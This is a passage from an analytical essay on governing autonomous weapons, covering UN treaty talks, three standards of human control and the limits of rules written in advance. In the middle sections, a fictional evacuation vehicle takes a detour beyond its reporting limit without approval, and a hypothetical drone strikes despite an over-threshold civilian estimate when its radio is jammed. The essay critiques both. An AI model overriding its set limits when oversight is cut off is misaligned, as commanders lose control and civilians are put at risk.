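Governments negotiate on autonomous weapons mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. They decide by consensus, so a single government can block an agreement. For years the central phrase was "meaningful human control", but Hepworth and colleagues note that the convention's expert group has now replaced it with "context-appropriate human judgement and control".

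Governments can accept the new phrase more easily because each can decide what its context requires, much as the Pentagon can decide what is "appropriate". This makes the details around the phrase more important. At a consultation in early 2026, some participants complained that wording on predictability, traceability and reliability had disappeared from the draft, according to *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*, a bulletin from the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will. Predictability is particularly important when nobody can intervene, because the commander's only protection is then knowing what the weapon will do.

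Support for a treaty grew quickly. Stop Killer Robots (2025), an international campaign, reported that 42 states said in September 2025 they were ready to negotiate on the group's draft. WILPF, a women's peace organisation, counted over 70 by the end of a one-week session in March 2026, after a group of African states joined. According to a UN transcript, the experts adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September. In October, 163 states backed a General Assembly committee's call to negotiate an instrument.

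The review conference of 16 to 20 November still produced no mandate for a binding treaty. Brazil and six other states had proposed formal negotiations, and about 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed this. The Ukrainian news site LB.ua repeats the Guardian's report that Russia dragged out the talks, which ran until the morning of 21 November. Ukraine was among the states that supported a protocol or were willing to accept one, although its own forces use drones that can finish an attack without a pilot. Ukraine may expect a treaty to permit such drones because a person still picks the vehicle they hit.

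*UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (Anews, 2026) reports a compromise that gives the expert group two years to draft an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a significant achievement, while the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) regretted a missed opportunity. Diplomats have made some progress by moving from listing possible elements to drafting a text. But the decision does not change any commander's duties before 2028, and the same governments can then block a binding text again. The majority could negotiate a treaty elsewhere, as other governments did over landmines and cluster munitions, but the United States, Russia and China have joined neither of those treaties.

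China's position in the talks is narrow. In 2018 it supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, which it defined by five features: they are lethal, no person controls them at any time during the task, nobody can stop them once they have started, they kill regardless of conditions or targets, and they learn in ways that exceed human expectations. Hepworth and colleagues call these criteria technologically and logically implausible. An army would have little use for a weapon that it can't stop and that attacks its own side, so a ban on weapons with all five features would barely restrict China.

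The last feature is nevertheless awkward for the PLA Daily article, which calls for combat systems that learn and evolve by themselves during a war. The article also calls for red lines and for people to keep final control. A supervised drone that updates its own targeting program might be acceptable under both the article and China's 2018 criteria, because someone could still switch it off.

In November 2024 Xi and President Joe Biden affirmed one specific limit, that people must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement fits the older Chinese view that machines should only assist with strategic decisions. It does not cover the systems that detect an attack, estimate its size and propose a response, and it includes no means of verification. A president who got all his information from one automated system would still control the decision as the statement requires,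 but unlike Stanislav Petrov in 1983, he might have no grounds for doubting what the system reported.

### Three standards of human control

The official texts combine elements of three standards, which put the person at different distances from the attack.

| | Approval of each action | Meaningful human control | Meaningful human command |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person's task | Accept or reject each attack | Supervise the system and intervene | Set the purpose and limits, and leave the execution to the machine |
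| What he must know | What the target is and how good the evidence is | How the system behaves and what it is doing now | How the system will interpret his orders in situations he won't see |
| Time he needs | Enough to check each target | Enough to notice a problem, understand it and stop it | Hours or days beforehand, perhaps none during the attack |
| Who answers for an error | The person who approved | The operator, with those who designed, tested and fielded the system | The commander, with his unit as a whole |

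Approval of each action is the easiest standard to verify, because a log can record who approved the action and when. But nobody can tell from the log whether that person examined anything first. This is the main weakness of the official assurances about Iran, since a record of approvals every few minutes would look the same whether or not each one involved careful judgement.

If an officer runs out of time to decide, the weapon holds fire when he must approve each attack but fires when he only has a veto. Suppose 36 hostile drones and four friendly aircraft appear, and he has time to check only half of each group but judges those correctly. With approval, the battery engages 18 drones, lets 18 through and hits no friendly aircraft. With a veto, it engages all 36 drones and two friendly aircraft. A commander might choose the veto when defending a city but require approval when his own pilots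 are returning to base.

Taiwan may soon face this choice, as it expects to complete an automated air-defence network called Huan Chan (寰展) at the end of 2026. A journalist from the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網 suggested in an interview with Chou Yu-ping, a former planning chief at Taiwan's air-defence command, that the human decision was moving from confirming a shot to calling it off at the last moment. Chou replied that officers without enough knowledge of their own could end up under the machine's control. He wants them to question its answer before they accept it. He also pointed out that they will have to decide yes or no from the probabilities on the screen.

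Hepworth and colleagues summarise four common elements of meaningful human control from the literature. Operators need training and clear information; they need a means of intervening and the time to use it; engineers must have tested the system until its behaviour is predictable and reliable; and someone must be accountable at every stage from the system's design to its retirement. An officer who gets 20 seconds and a list of names would not meet this standard, even if he approved every name himself.

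The ICRC objects to autonomous weapons because their users probably won't know who or what the weapons will strike, or when and where (*A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons*, 2026). It regards these weapons as already in use, whereas Hepworth and colleagues find it difficult to name a fully autonomous weapon that anyone has successfully deployed. The disagreement is partly about definitions. The Phalanx gun, for example, fires by itself in automatic mode, but its crew knows roughly what it will shoot at.

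The time requirement rules out meaningful control in some engagements. Chou expects air defences to rely more on passive sensors, such as infrared cameras, because a radar reveals its position as soon as it transmits. But passive sensors give a shorter warning distance. The crew in the earlier air-defence example had 130 seconds after detecting the aircraft at 60 kilometres, but would have ten if a passive sensor detected it at 24. Ten seconds is too short to examine fragmentary evidence with any interface, so the force must exercise its control earlier, accept more risk to its radars, or leave some targets alone.

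Hepworth and colleagues see this as a reason to give up the standard. They argue that it defeats the purpose of autonomy and that continuous supervision fails when an enemy cuts the link. Under their alternative, meaningful human command, a person gives a machine an intent, as a commander would a subordinate, and the machine may divide the mission and delegate parts to other machines. A person remains in command, which is consistent with Norlander's rule that only humans command.

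### The detour

Hepworth and colleagues illustrate meaningful human command with a fictional example. A soldier is badly wounded, and enemy air defences prevent a helicopter from collecting him. His commander assigns the evacuation to an unmanned ground vehicle, which offers three routes. The commander chooses the partly covered one and tells the vehicle to prioritise concealment over speed. If a necessary detour adds more than 5 per cent to the journey, the vehicle must notify him and make a recommendation. The vehicle repeats the order back and sets off.

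Dust forces the vehicle to slow down, which adds 2 or 3 per cent and stays within its authority. Then a fallen tree blocks the track, and the detour would add 7 per cent. The vehicle reports this, but the message doesn't get through. The vehicle takes the detour at once. The commander approves when he learns of it partway through, and the soldier reaches the surgeon alive.

Hepworth and colleagues treat the detour as a good example of disciplined initiative, and in this case it was. The commander wanted to save a life, and a vehicle that waited for a signal might have let the man die. But he approved the decision only after the vehicle had made it, so if it had chosen badly, he could only have disapproved afterwards.

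The example also becomes much less reassuring if the mission is an attack. Suppose that a drone is ordered to destroy a launcher, but to report back if it estimates more than five civilian deaths. It estimates seven, but its radio is jammed, and it attacks anyway because destroying the launcher was the purpose of the mission. If losing contact loosens a machine's limits, jamming will loosen them across a whole battlefield. A safer design would tighten the limits on harm when the link fails, so that the drone waits or returns. The drone would sometimes lose the target, but any limit on harm has that consequence.

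*AI in Future C2* (Bakken, Lund-Kordahl and Bjurström, 2023) uses "automation" for standardizing and speeding up a decision, and "autonomy" for the machine's influence on how valuable each outcome is. A vehicle that finds the quickest covered route is only automated in this sense. When it put the soldier's life above the 5 per cent limit, it weighed one of its commander's aims against another. Meaningful human command keeps a person's judgement central if the commander has fixed such trade-offs himself, but a machine that may revise them takes over part of that judgement as well as the execution.

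A human subordinate may revise them too, and mission command relies on this. But Hepworth and colleagues find that machines clearly meet only two of the usual conditions for mission command, competence and accepting risk. Accepting risk is easier for a machine because it can't die or face a court martial. Machines only partly meet the conditions of shared understanding, following the commander's intent, carrying out mission orders and showing disciplined initiative, and they can't share mutual trust.

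Misunderstood orders are another danger. In 2003, an order to ready the Patriot launchers caused one to fire. Repeating the order back, as the vehicle does, might have caught that error if the system had also stated what it would do next. The crew needed to hear "the first available launcher will fire", not just "bringing launchers to ready".

Hepworth and colleagues reject the idea of an accountability gap. People design, test, authorise and deploy every weapon, so they see a chain of human decisions behind whatever it does. This is true, but a long chain can make it harder to hold anyone to account. If the designer followed the specification, the tester passed the system and the commander gave a reasonable order, each may have acted properly even if the machine hit a hospital. Hepworth and colleagues would place accountability with the unit and its established controls. A state can pay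 compensation for what its unit did and change the unit's procedures, but a court can punish only individuals, and it usually needs proof of what they knew or intended.

None of the three standards would have saved the school in Minab by itself. People approved the target and could have intervened, but they apparently lacked the analyst's correction or did not look for it. An order to strike the military compound and spare schools would have relied on the same outdated entry. All three standards depend on accurate information reaching the person or the machine, but only meaningful human control explicitly requires it.

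### Can rules written beforehand replace judgement?

Both the PLA Daily article and meaningful human command move the commander's judgement to before the fight, when he can consult lawyers and local experts, test the rules in a simulation and think without being under fire. The captain of the Vincennes, whose crew shot down an airliner in 1988, might have done better with a firm rule than with his judgement under stress. A rule also stays the same throughout a hard campaign, while an officer who has become angry or exhausted might decide differently than he did at the start.

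Kate Devitt, who introduced the term "meaningful human command" to this debate in 2023, took the idea of advance instructions from medicine, where patients write directives telling doctors how to treat them if they can no longer speak for themselves. But Angela Fagerlin and Carl Schneider argued in 2004 that these directives often fail, partly because people can't predict what they will want in an illness they have never had. A commander who writes rules for an unfamiliar city has a similar problem, and the people who bear the consequences of those rules had no part in writing them.

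The number of possible situations grows too fast for anyone to consider them all. If ten yes-or-no facts matter to an attack, such as whether the vehicle is moving, whether it is armed and whether people stand nearby, they can combine in 1,024 ways. Twenty can combine in over a million. Whoever writes the rules can deal with this by forbidding an attack in every combination they haven't expressly allowed. That makes the rules safer, but the enemy can then defend himself easily by creating an unusual situation.

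The law also requires attackers to respond to what they find during an attack. Under the 1977 Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, to which China is a party and the United States is not, they must cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military. They may not attack soldiers who surrender. A commander who only wrote the machine's rules beforehand can't notice either event, so the machine must detect it or someone with a working link to the machine must be watching. If neither is possible, the attack proceeds without a judgement that the law requires at the time.

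Rules work better when the weapon has little opportunity to meet something unexpected. If other conditions are equal, the number of such encounters is roughly

unexpected encounters = encounters per square kilometre per hour × area × hours × share that the rules don't cover

A drone that searches 100 square kilometres for six hours will have 3,600 times as many as one that searches one square kilometre for ten minutes. The ICRC has long recommended human supervision of autonomous weapons and limits on their area, duration and types of target. This calculation shows why such limits may protect civilians more than another promise of human control would. The limits also keep the commander's knowledge useful, because what he knew about one square kilometre ten minutes ago is probably still true.

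The same reasoning suggests giving rules an expiry time. A commander may correctly judge at six in the morning that only military vehicles use a certain road, but refugees may have reached it by noon. If his authorisation lapses after an hour, he or another officer has to check the road again before the machines may continue. Whoever renews the permission may do so without checking, as people also do when approving targets, but he would have more time to check than the officer who has ten seconds to decide about an aircraft.

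Written rules can therefore replace a commander's judgement during the fighting when the task is narrow and short, the commander knows the place, and the machine can reliably recognize the exceptions. Defending a ship against incoming missiles comes close to meeting these conditions, but sending a swarm to hunt vehicles for days across inhabited country does not. The PLA Daily article calls for rules to govern a whole force of "micro-decision centres" that keeps changing as it fights. The commander of such a force would have made many decisions before the battle, but about situations he could only imagine and machines that would have changed somewhat since he tested them.
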